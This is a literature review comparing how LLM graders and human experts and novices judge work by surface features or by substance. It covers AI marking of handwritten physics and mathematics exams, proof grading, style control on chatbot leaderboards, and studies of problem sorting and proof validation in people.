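Later models read handwriting directly. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 mark 342 scripts, and its totals had an $R^2$ of 0.85 with the teaching assistants' totals. Part of that agreement was easy to achieve because many students skipped some or all of the open-ended problems, and any grader that can recognise a blank page will mark those as a person would.

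GPT-5 had particular trouble with *follow-through credit*, which markers give for correct work based on an earlier mistake. In one script, a student made a sign error and then calculated correctly from the wrong value. The teaching assistant gave the point for the later step, but GPT-5 didn't. A grader that rewarded only a solution's appearance would probably have given it, since the later work looked fine. GPT-5 seems to have compared the result with the correct one instead of checking whether the step followed from the student's previous line.

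The researchers estimated each student's ability and each item's difficulty, then had a person check the marks that differed from what those estimates predicted. With strict settings, $R^2$ rose to 0.95, but people had to mark about 70% of the items. The filter also misses wrong marks that match the expected ones, such as when GPT-5 wrongly gives a strong student a point that strong students usually earn.

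*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the most favourable to AI marking. GPT-5.5 marked the work of 416 candidates in two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university quantum mechanics exam, using detailed rubrics that covered partial credit, alternative methods and follow-through. After a first round, the researchers studied its disagreements with the official marks, revised the instructions and had it mark everything again. Its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second.

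| Exam | Parts marked | Exact match, first → second round | More than 1 point apart, first → second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, national theory exam | 4,200 | 61% → 71% | 15% → 8% |
| Olympiad, final theory exams | 1,482 | 70% → 75% | 8% → 6% |
| Olympiad, final experiments | 416 | 45% → 56% | 25% → 14% |
| Quantum mechanics | 960 | 63% → 69% | 8% → 4% |

In both rounds, the five students GPT-5.5 ranked highest of the 26 at the final selection camp were the five the examiners had chosen for the national team. A random choice of five would match theirs about once in 66,000 attempts, so the model's scores evidently strongly reflected the quality of the physics. On the national exam, however, it found only three of the examiners' top ten in the first round and seven in the second. The final selection combined five papers per student, which gave errors more chance to cancel.

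The second round used the same scripts as the first, and the researchers had revised the instructions after seeing where the first round went wrong. GPT-5.5 never saw the official marks, but it was retested on the scripts that had guided the revision, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a new exam.

The marks on individual parts are more revealing than the totals. In the second round, GPT-5.5 gave some credit on 20% of the parts that examiners marked zero. These zero-mark parts include questions that students left blank, which should be easy to mark, so the share of written wrong answers that earned undeserved credit was probably higher than 20%. Pathak and colleagues recommend the system as a second reader under an examiner's control.

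### Misread work and misjudged work

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether marking errors come from poor reading or from poor judgement of the physics or mathematics. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, examined 600 photographed solutions from two university courses. Their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with instructors on 95% of rubric items. The researchers checked each disagreement and traced 87% of the model's errors to misreading.

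Gemini gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld deserved credit. When a photo of a student's work was blurred or rotated, the models sometimes misread it as containing text that resembled the reference solution. Less often, a model read the work correctly but gave full credit even though a required element was missing.

By contrast, *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) links errors in marking handwritten physics more to reasoning ability than to reading. Across the models it compares, how well a model solves the problems is related to how accurately it marks flawed solutions. The two studies can both be right, since misreading may cause most errors on routine calculations while weak reasoning matters more on harder problems.

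All the models in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* also marked perfect solutions more accurately than imperfect ones. This is weak evidence of grading ability, because a grader that gave full marks to everything would mark every perfect solution correctly. Accuracy in awarding partial credit is a better test of whether a grader follows the reasoning.

None of these exam studies compared neater and messier write-ups of the same reasoning, so they can't measure a preference for polish. They do suggest that terse work is at a disadvantage. An earlier study by Kortemeyer reached an $R^2$ of 0.84 on synthetic, wordier physics solutions, far higher than on the thermodynamics scripts. Kortemeyer and colleagues therefore advise students to write more, which gives the software more chances to recover from a misread symbol.

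### Human marks as a standard

Agreement figures also depend on the people who supply the reference marks. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (Chen and Wan, 2024) used two independent human markers rather than treating one as correct. They marked students' typed explanations of how they had solved three introductory physics problems. Each explanation was marked against three yes-or-no criteria, and two markers agreed only if they matched on all three. GPT-4o marked each explanation five times, and the researchers took its most common verdict. The table gives the results with the final prompts.

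| Problem | Explanations | Two people agree | GPT-4o agrees with each person | GPT-4o differs from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on two water slides | 96 | 74.0% | 78.1%, 71.9% | 13.5% |
| Ball and spring | 83 | 72.3% | 81.9%, 77.1% | 8.4% |
| Colliding boulders | 77 | 70.1% | 66.2%, 76.6% | 16.9% |

GPT-4o agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other, which Chen and Wan call human-level accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can grade the substance of an explanation when the criteria are specific. The criteria here concerned the principles a student applied, such as conservation of energy. The explanations were typed, so handwriting could not affect the grades.

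On the spring problem, GPT-4o penalised correct answers for how they were written, which is a different kind of surface judgement from rewarding polish. One criterion required both gravitational and elastic potential energy. Some students left out the elastic term for the final state because it was zero there, and GPT-4o marked them down. It also missed correct answers that described a height in words instead of with the expected formula. Adding these cases to the rubric reduced the share of single-run verdicts that differed from both people's from 21.7% to 9.6%. But the researchers had found the cases in the same 83 explanations, so the improvement may be smaller on a new class. For the boulder problem, they had also removed ten students who used a valid alternative method, although such answers are a good test of whether a grader looks beyond the expected wording.

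Grading each explanation repeatedly revealed only some of the errors. On the water-slide problem, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in all five runs in about 31% of the cases where its final verdict differed from those of both human graders. A teacher who reviewed only the explanations on which the runs disagreed would have missed these cases.

A grader can agree with human markers as often as they agree with each other and still be well short of perfect. Suppose two markers each judge a yes-or-no criterion correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors. They agree with each other on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of answers, whereas a perfect grader would agree with either of them on 90%. A grader could also exceed 90% agreement with a marker by making the same mistakes.

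Studies differ in whether and how they check the human marks used as a reference. In the physics study by Pathak and colleagues, a second person checked each mark, and students could ask for a review. For *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed every disagreement between two sets of human marks and set the final grade. This removes careless errors but leaves the final grade dependent on one person's view. The calculus study assumed that all the teaching assistants' decisions were correct, so some of the errors attributed to GPT-5 may be the assistants' own.

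### Proofs in ordinary language

Proofs can't be graded by checking a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had expert markers score language models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They then gave the same proofs to two LLM graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. The factor is so large partly because the experts' scores were close to zero, but the graders still gave substantial credit for reasoning that the experts rejected.

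Graders improved quickly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level tests. An automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and given reference solutions and marking guidelines scored proofs from 14 models. Its average scores for each model correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

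The same work reports a much less favourable result on its grading benchmark, in which models sort 1,000 proofs, also marked by experts, into four categories from incorrect to correct. The best model chose the right category little more than half the time. The task was harder because the models had no reference solution or guidelines. The two results also use different measures, and misjudging individual proofs hardly lowers a correlation between averages if the mistakes affect all 14 models about equally.

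In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared automatic graders' scores with those of experts, who marked 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The best grader combined a strong reasoning model with a reference solution, a marking scheme and repeated grading, and its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. Ma and colleagues also used it to choose the best of 16 proofs. Experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the choices of a simple accept-or-reject grader and 4.62 for the best possible choices. It therefore closed 78% of the gap between the simple grader and the best possible result. This is strong evidence that the grader was responding to the mathematics, because choosing the proof with the highest score tends to expose proofs that a grader overrates.

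An average error doesn't measure how often a grader accepts a flawed proof, which matters most to someone who wants to rely on the result. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are sound, and a grader accepts all of these and 10% of the flawed ones. It gives the right verdict on 91% of the proofs, but nine of every 19 it accepts are flawed. If the same grader judged a stronger model's proofs, a far smaller share of those it accepted would be flawed, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the proofs were sound.

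This uncertainty still affected practice in 2026. MathArena, for instance, had people review every olympiad solution that its LLM judges had graded. A formal proof avoids the problem when the theorem can be stated in Lean.

### Style control on leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by pairwise votes, and style can affect those votes as well as scores. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into ratings. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, added style to this model:

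$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ is the rating of model A, $z_A$ describes the style of its answer, and $\gamma$ contains one weight for each style feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. For each feature, the difference between two answers is divided by their total. The regression estimates the ratings and the style weights together, so if a model wins mainly with longer answers, some of its wins are attributed to $\gamma$ and its $\beta$ is lower.

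Length had about eight times the weight of the next most heavily weighted feature. With style controlled, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The voters are people, so the adjustment measures a human preference. Developers who train reward models on similar votes pass that preference on to their graders.

The adjusted rating still separates style from substance imperfectly. If longer answers win because they contain more correct information, the regression attributes some of that merit to length. It also controls for only four features. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. It ranked second, and style control lowered it only to fifth. The public version later ranked about 32nd. The two versions may have differed in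 more than style, but tone is an obvious candidate for what the four features missed.

Researchers can test a style adjustment for an LLM judge by deliberately changing the style of the answers. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose and compared the results with its standard answers. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Adjusting for length with a regression narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap may be partly justified, since very short answers can leave out useful information.

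### Models judging their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on professional tasks from its own office, which have no answer key. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the models' work on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

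An agent doing such work alone must also grade it, to decide which draft to keep and when a task is finished. If it overrates its own drafts, it will stop too early or discard a colleague's better version.

A model may overrate its own work because the style is familiar. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models to recognise their own text and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured that text. A model may also overrate its work because it can't see the flaws. If it overlooked a flaw when designing a research plan, it will probably overlook the same flaw when reviewing the plan. Where a model prefers its own work to better human work, rewriting the human work in the model's style would help separate these explanations. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause, and if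 it persisted, overlooked flaws would be more likely.

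## How experts and novices sort problems

Psychologists have studied a similar contrast between surface and substance in people, but the best-known experiments concern problems rather than solutions. Researchers asked people to sort physics problems into groups, then checked whether they had sorted them by the objects in the problems or by the laws needed to solve them.

The idea that expertise might change what a physicist sees in a problem came partly from research on chess, where expertise seems to change what a player sees on the board. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, describe how masters who saw a position for five seconds remembered it far better than novices. When the pieces were placed at random, masters did no better than novices. Masters seem to remember familiar patterns of three to six pieces, while novices remember single pieces.

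### The original experiment

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics PhD students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices) to group 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The problems came from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters, and each was on its own card. The sorters had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first. They then sorted the cards a second time and explained their groups.

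Experts and novices made nearly the same number of categories, averaging 8.4 and 8.6 respectively. People in both groups sorted the cards almost the same way the second time as they had the first. The experts were slower at first, taking 45 seconds per problem compared with the novices' 30.

Experts and novices grouped the problems very differently. The *surface features* of a problem are the objects it mentions (such as a pulley), its physics terms (such as "friction"), and its physical arrangement (such as a block on a slope). Its *deep structure* is the law that governs the solution. One of the problems concerned a block on a 30-degree slope. Seven of the eight novices grouped it with another problem about a block on a slope. Six of the eight experts grouped it with a problem about a block and a spring, because they would solve both by keeping track of energy.

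The table shows each group's four largest categories, under the labels the sorters gave them. The eight people in each group sorted 24 problems each, making 192 placements per group.

| Experts' label | Sorters | Placements | Novices' label | Sorters | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 6 | 36 | Angular motion | 7 | 39 |
| Energy principles | 6 | 33 | Springs | 6 | 17 |
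| Momentum principles | 6 | 30 | Inclined planes | 4 | 15 |
| Angular motion | 6 | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 2 | 11 |

The contrast is clear but not complete. Two experts had a category for springs, and two novices had one for momentum principles. "Angular motion" appears in both lists and could mean either things that spin or the laws of rotation. The experts' three categories named after laws cover only 99 of their 192 placements, just over half.

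### Separating objects from laws

Ordinary textbook problems don't fully separate sorting by object from sorting by law. If most spring problems in a set are also energy problems, both methods produce much the same piles. The jacket solutions raised the same difficulty, since a grader given only sound, polished answers and flawed, plain ones could be judging by soundness or by polish.

For their second study, Chi and colleagues therefore assembled 20 problems in which the objects varied more or less independently of the physical laws. Two of the problems describe the same scene, in which a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. In one, the solver has to find the tension in the rope, which requires analyzing forces. In the other, the solver has to find how fast the man hits the ground, which is easier to work out from energy. Someone who sorts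 by objects should group these two problems together, while someone who sorts by laws should separate them.

Two other problems were worded in terms of energy, although the main law needed to solve them is conservation of momentum. For example, a problem might give a bullet's kinetic energy and ask how fast a block moves after the bullet lodges in it. Much of the kinetic energy turns into heat in the collision, but the total momentum stays the same, so the speed has to be calculated from momentum. A novice put both problems in a pile labelled "Conservation of Energy". The label names a law, but the novice chose it from the wording, so a study that classifies sorters by the names of their categories could mistake this novice for an expert.

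Chi and colleagues report that their results confirmed their prediction, but they describe the sorting of four individuals and give no totals for larger groups.

| Sorter | How the sorter grouped the 20 problems |
|---|---|
| Novice with one mechanics course | Mostly by objects, such as "Always a block of some mass hanging down" |
| Fourth-year physics undergraduate | By laws, but with separate piles for springs, pulleys and slopes |
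| PhD student | By three laws, with four problems under a different law from the researchers' choice |
| Physics professor | By laws, with one problem under a different law from the researchers' choice |

The professor had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve these problems for another of the studies. The professor's sort is therefore a useful check on the researchers' classification, but weak evidence of what experts see at first glance. The four sorts are consistent with a gradual shift from sorting by objects to sorting by laws, but four people are too few to establish it.

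The classification involved some judgement. The assistant who selected the problems, an engineering student, could solve some of them using either forces or energy, and listed each of those under the law that gave the simpler or more elegant solution. A sorter who preferred the other valid method would appear to have made a mistake.

### The knowledge behind the categories

The remaining two studies examined what people know about each category and which cues lead them to it. Each had only two experts and two novices.

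In the third study, participants had three minutes to say everything they could about a category label and how to solve problems of that type. Given "inclined plane", one novice talked about the angle, the block's mass and height, and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, said when each applies, and then listed much the same physical details as the novice. Experts therefore know the surface features too, but they also know which method to use and when. One expert's rule was to use conservation of energy if the slope is smooth, whereas one novice's rule for pulley problems was to try to neglect the pulley.

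In the fourth study, participants read the 20 problems from the second study and described their "basic approach" to each. The two experts named laws and agreed on almost every problem. The two novices had earned A grades in mechanics, but they either spoke very generally about relating things to one another or went straight to detailed equations.

One problem involved a block that falls onto a spring and asked how far the spring compresses. An expert noticed that the block drops from a height, thought of energy, and checked that the problem had a clear beginning and end and no friction. If the block has weight $mg$ and falls a distance $h$ before it touches a spring of stiffness $k$, the maximum compression $x$ satisfies

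$$mg(h+x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

A novice recalled one formula for the force of gravity and another for the force of a spring, and set them equal:

$$mg = kx.$$

Both force formulas are correct, but setting them equal gives the point where the forces balance, and the block is still moving there. If a block weighing 10 newtons falls 0.4 metres onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the spring's maximum compression is 0.4 metres, while the novice's equation gives 0.1 metres.

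When Chi and colleagues asked what had led people to their approach, the novices named things in the text, such as friction, gravity and pulleys, while the experts named features they had to infer, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of outside forces. In a separate test, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty. The experts circled fewer words, and novices had also circled nearly all of them. The experts therefore seemed to draw more from the same words rather than read different parts of the problem.

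The studies do not settle whether people understand a problem before they categorise it or use a tentative category to guide their understanding. The experts' slower first sort fits the idea that they analysed each problem more deeply before placing it. But one expert in the fourth study named a possible law after reading, on average, only 20% of a problem. Chi and colleagues favour the view that an early guess guides the rest of the reading. If they are right, surface features should sometimes mislead experts too.

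### Surface features also affect experts

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but similar surface features clearly made their judgements worse. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use deep structure under certain conditions, so the difference between the groups is one of degree.

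In a second experiment, Hardiman and colleagues compared novices with the same amount of experience. Those who reasoned more from principles sorted problems more like experts and scored higher in problem solving. This makes it less likely that sorting depends only on how many physics courses someone has taken. It doesn't show that seeing the principle caused the higher scores, since more able students might do better at both.

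In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2011) tested 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven faculty members. Each person grouped 25 problems on paper and explained each group. Mason and Singh rated a category "good" if it was based on the relevant physics principles, and they accepted any valid method of solution. Three physics professors independently rated a sample of the categories and agreed with one another more than 95% of the time.

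On average, students in a calculus-based course placed 34.4% of the problems in good categories, and students in an algebra-based course placed 18.7%. The graduate students' results overlapped heavily with those of the calculus students and were closer to them than to the professors' results. The original experiment used PhD students as its experts, so its two groups may not represent novices and experts in general.

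One set of problems included seven from Chi and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of people who used each category at least once. A dash means the original tables don't list the category for that group.

| Category | Original novices (8) | Original experts (8) | Algebra students, seven original problems (109) | Calculus students, other problems (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | – | 19% | 18% |
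| Pulleys | 37.5% | – | 16% | 2% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Newton's laws | – | 75% | 18% | 38% |
| Energy principles | – | 75% | 31% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 11% | 64% |

Mason and Singh read the dashes as zeros and find it hard to explain why none of the original novices used Newton's laws or energy principles. But the original tables list only labels that at least two people in a group used, so one novice could have used either category without it being listed. If 31% of students would use an energy category, the algebra students' rate, there is a 24% chance that at most one student in a group of eight would use one. At the calculus students' rate of 73%, the chance is below one in a thousand. The calculus students may resemble the original novices more closely, but they sorted different problems, so neither comparison is exact.

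The category names also make the calculus students look more expert than they were. Almost three quarters of them had an energy category, but they placed only about a third of the problems in good categories. A student can have the right label and put the wrong problems under it, as the novice did with the energy-worded problems.

Students who sort problems by surface features may still know which principle solves them. In interviews, some students chose "friction" as a category even though they knew that Newton's second law would solve the problem. One explained that "force" seemed too vague because it covered so many problems. A professor given the same instructions assumed that the task was to sort by physical laws. Some of the difference between how students and professors sorted may therefore come from how they understood the task.

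Professors, too, sometimes put a problem under the wrong law, or listed only one law when the problem needed two. When Mason and Singh asked some of them to reconsider or outline a solution, they corrected their errors. This suggests that familiar cues can mislead even experienced physicists when they don't work a problem through.

### Why replications often fail

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, write that attempts to repeat the original experiment fail more often than not. They base this on an informal survey of physics education researchers. Researchers rarely publish such failures, so nobody knows the exact rate. The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly, because the original researchers discarded most of their problems. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) instead used 60 old exam questions to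 test how a language model sorts problems.

Wolf and colleagues had 18 physics professors and 23 students sort 50 problems. As in the original experiment, the number of categories did not distinguish the groups. The researchers then compared the sorts problem by problem. If $X^r_{ij}$ is the number of piles in which sorter $r$ put problems $i$ and $j$ together, the distance between sorters $r$ and $s$ is

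$$d_{rs} = \sum_{i<j}\left|X^r_{ij}-X^s_{ij}\right|.$$

Suppose there are four problems: two about a pulley and two about a slope, with one of each about forces and the other about energy. Sorting by object joins two pairs of problems and sorting by law joins two different pairs, so the distance between the sorts is 4. Putting all four problems in one pile joins all six pairs, which is also a distance of 4 from each of the other sorts. On this measure, the size of a person's piles can therefore matter as much as their reason for sorting that way.

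Pile size was the largest source of variation among the 41 sorters. Some, whom Wolf and colleagues call "stackers", made a few large piles, while "spreaders" made many small ones. There were stackers and spreaders among both professors and students. The difference between professors and students was only the second-largest source of variation. The measure may exaggerate the importance of pile size, because one pile of 25 problems joins 300 pairs, while five piles of five join only 50. Even so, a small experiment could easily miss a difference in expertise if the sorters also vary widely in how finely they divide the problems.

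The choice of problems also affects the results. Wolf and colleagues describe earlier work by Veldhuis, who gave four problem sets to 94 introductory students, five more advanced students and 20 professors. Two sets used ordinary textbook problems and gave no clear result. In the other two, each problem combined one law with one surface feature, much like the crossed problems in the original second study. Here the professors sorted by principle, but the novices sorted in a more complex way than by surface features.

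Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, looked for the properties that make a set work. Using the sorts of the 50 problems, Wolf took 275,000 random subsets of ten problems and calculated how well each one separated professors from students. Some separated them almost completely and others hardly at all. The sets that worked best had three properties:

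- They drew on many textbook chapters, so the problems involved a range of laws.
- They called for different kinds of task, such as drawing a flow chart of a solution as well as calculating an answer.
- They contained easy problems.

The range of chapters mattered most. Wolf suggests that easy problems work better because neither experts nor novices can make sense of a very hard one, so both sort it roughly at random. That explanation seems less likely for professors sorting first-year mechanics. The flow-chart tasks may have helped partly because these students rarely saw such tasks in their computer-marked homework.

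These results need a test with new people. Nobody sorted the ten-problem sets separately, and a person might group ten problems differently without the other 40 present. The results for all the subsets also came from the same 41 sorters, so some subsets may have separated the groups by chance. The measured properties explained about 43% of the variation in how well the subsets separated the groups. Some of the rest may be due to the problems' surface features, which Wolf did not code.

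If objects and laws go together in a set of problems, sorting by object and sorting by law give similar piles, and the experiment can't detect the difference. The failed replications therefore don't show that experts and novices see problems in the same way. But results from a carefully selected set can't show how often surface features mislead people on ordinary problems, where those features are often a useful guide to the law.

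### Whether teaching changes how people sort

Experts and novices differ in more than their training, since people who go on to a PhD in physics may have been better at it from the start. Schoenfeld and Herrmann (1982) reduced this confound in *Problem Perception and Knowledge Structure in Expert and Novice Mathematical Problem Solvers* by testing the same students before and after a month-long intensive course in mathematical problem solving. At first the students grouped problems by the words and objects in them. After the course, they grouped them more as experts do, by the principles or methods needed to solve them.

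This is better evidence that learning changes how people see problems than a comparison of undergraduates with PhD students, and it shows that the change can begin within weeks. However, a course on solution methods may teach students which similarities their teachers consider important, as well as how to recognise them. Testing the students on unfamiliar problems would help show whether they had learned more than a new way to label problems.

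Another approach is to guide novices' analysis directly. *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education* (1982) describes the idea of training students to follow a detailed model of how experts solve problems. Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues tried something similar in physics, requiring novices to consider principles, concepts and procedures in a set order. The novices then judged which problems had similar solutions more as experts do. Some novices evidently know more about deep structure than they use unprompted, which fits Hardiman and colleagues' finding that novices can use it under certain conditions.

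### What sorting measures

Sorting tests what kind of problem people think they are facing before they solve it. Choosing a sensible approach depends on this judgement, but carrying out that approach takes other skills. Mason and Singh suggest that some people who sort a problem correctly may still have trouble setting out the solution.

Judging a finished solution is a different task from sorting problems. Researchers can observe part of the checking process by recording readers' eye movements over a proof, but a sorting experiment includes no solution to check. A physicist might see at once that a problem calls for conservation of energy, then miss a wrong sign in someone else's solution. Another reader might find the wrong sign by checking the algebra line by line, without knowing why the solution uses conservation of energy.

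The word "surface" also means different things in sorting problems and grading solutions. The surface features of a problem are part of its content, such as a pulley or a slope, while those of a solution are part of its form, such as headings, length and tone. A student who groups problems by their pulleys may not prefer solutions with tidy headings, and sorting experiments don't test for that preference.

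Sorting and judging are still plausibly linked. A student who sees the falling block as a springs-and-gravity problem might accept a solution that sets $mg$ equal to $kx$, because both formulas are familiar and correct. The student would then miss the error because they misunderstood the problem, and a messier layout would not make it easier to find.

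## How experts and novices check proofs and mark work

Checking a proof is closer to a grader's task than sorting problems is. Several of the main experiments use the same four student-written arguments for the theorem that, for any positive integer $n$, if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then $n$ is a multiple of 3. One argument is valid but awkwardly written, another is full of algebra mistakes, a third leaves out the key step, and the last proves the wrong statement.

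### Students' first verdicts

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates taking their first course on writing proofs. Of the students' 32 answers on first reading, 15 were right, eight were wrong and nine were unsure. In all eight wrong answers, students accepted a flawed argument. Selden and Selden describe this performance as about chance level. Leaving out the unsure answers, the students were right 15 times out of 23, and someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

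By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, never revealed whether an argument was valid, but asked and answered questions and eventually stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. The students could evidently find many of the faults with some prompting, though the study can't separate the effect of the prompting from that of rereading the arguments.

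The students mostly found local faults, such as one letter standing for two different numbers. In the argument with the bad algebra, most of them spent a long time on a line containing four mistakes, although the next line only repeats an assumption and doesn't depend on the faulty one. They rarely commented on an argument's overall structure.

Selden and Selden call notation and calculations the "surface features" of a proof. Unlike headings or tone, these features are part of the content, since changing a formula can change the argument. A student who concentrates on them is checking only part of that content.

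### Accepting a proof of the converse

The last of the four arguments begins with an $n$ whose square is a multiple of 3. It then says that $n = 3m$ for some positive integer $m$ and calculates

$$n^2 = (3m)^2 = 9m^2 = 3(3m^2).$$

This shows that if $n$ is a multiple of 3, then so is $n^2$, which is the *converse* of the theorem. Replacing 3 with 4 makes the problem obvious. The algebra is still correct, since $n = 4m$ gives $n^2 = 16m^2 = 4(4m^2)$, but the corresponding theorem is false, because $2^2$ is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not.

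Four of the eight students accepted this argument at first, and only two rejected it. One student wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". Only two students ever identified it as a proof of the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. Working out a proof may have taught them what the argument had to establish, or they may just have been the strongest students.

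In *Impact of Proof Validation on Proof Writing in Abstract Algebra* (2010), Powers, Craviotto and Grassl found that some students who didn't notice that a proof established the converse of the theorem admitted they hadn't read the theorem before trying to follow the proof. A reader who doesn't know what an argument is supposed to prove can't notice that it proves something else, however carefully they check the algebra.

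### Tracking readers' eyes

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 18 first-year mathematics students with 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Each person read six arguments on a screen that recorded their eye movements, and judged each valid or invalid. The first four were the arguments from the earlier study.

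| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mistakes in algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Valid but awkward | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Key step missing | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Proves the converse | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Derives the integral of $1/x$ from a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6. One false statement about primes | 0 | 8 |

The mathematicians all rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes (1, 4 and 6). The students accepted them 28 times out of 54, a false positive rate of 52%. They accepted the proof of the converse exactly as often as the valid proof.

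Argument 6 most resembles a polished but flawed solution. Its conclusion, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, is true. The argument is sound except for one step, the false claim that every number with this remainder is divisible by a prime with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Eight students accepted the argument.

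The students were not lenient about every argument. Only 22% of them accepted argument 3, compared with 42% of the mathematicians. Argument 3 contains almost no calculation, so it may have looked unfinished to the students, but it does have a gap, so rejecting it is reasonable.

The students may have made mistakes partly because they spent less time reading the words. In the eye-movement data, students spent an average of 55% of their reading time on formulae, and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same total time on formulae (370 seconds for students and 349 for mathematicians), but these averages imply that mathematicians spent roughly 430 seconds on the rest of the text and students about 300. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the students paid less attention to the logic, since the words carry most of the logical connections.

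The students' eyes also rested longer each time they stopped on a formula (433 milliseconds compared with 343), which usually indicates greater effort. The algebra may have taken so much of their attention that they had little left for the argument, even if they knew the words mattered.

The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, mostly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for *warrants*, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. To test this, they counted how often readers of argument 6 looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did so 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, compared with 5.0 more times for students.

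These figures seem to be totals, and argument 6 has six steps that need a warrant but only two that don't. A reader who looked back equally often at every step would therefore have a higher total for the steps that need one. But for this to explain the whole gap, mathematicians would have to look back three times as often as students. Over all six arguments they moved between lines only about 50% more often, so the result probably does reflect some search for warrants. It doesn't show that the search caused the mathematicians' better verdicts, because they also knew far more mathematics.

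### How mathematicians reach a verdict

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had eight mathematicians think aloud while they judged the same four arguments and some harder ones. Seven first worked out an argument's structure, such as proof by contradiction, and checked that its assumptions suited that structure before they checked each line. One mathematician rejected an argument that proved the converse of the claim on reading its second line, which assumed the claim's conclusion.

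The mathematicians often checked claims informally. They read 225 claims that needed judging and accepted 122 of them without comment. They were unsure about 77 others at first but then found a reason to accept them. They constructed a proper proof in 15 of these cases, gave an informal argument in 33, and relied on examples in 19. One mathematician accepted the true claim that $3^a + 1$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever $a$ is even, after trying only $a = 2$. Despite these shortcuts, all eight mathematicians caught the false claim about primes and rejected that argument. All 12 mathematicians in the eye-tracking study also rejected it.

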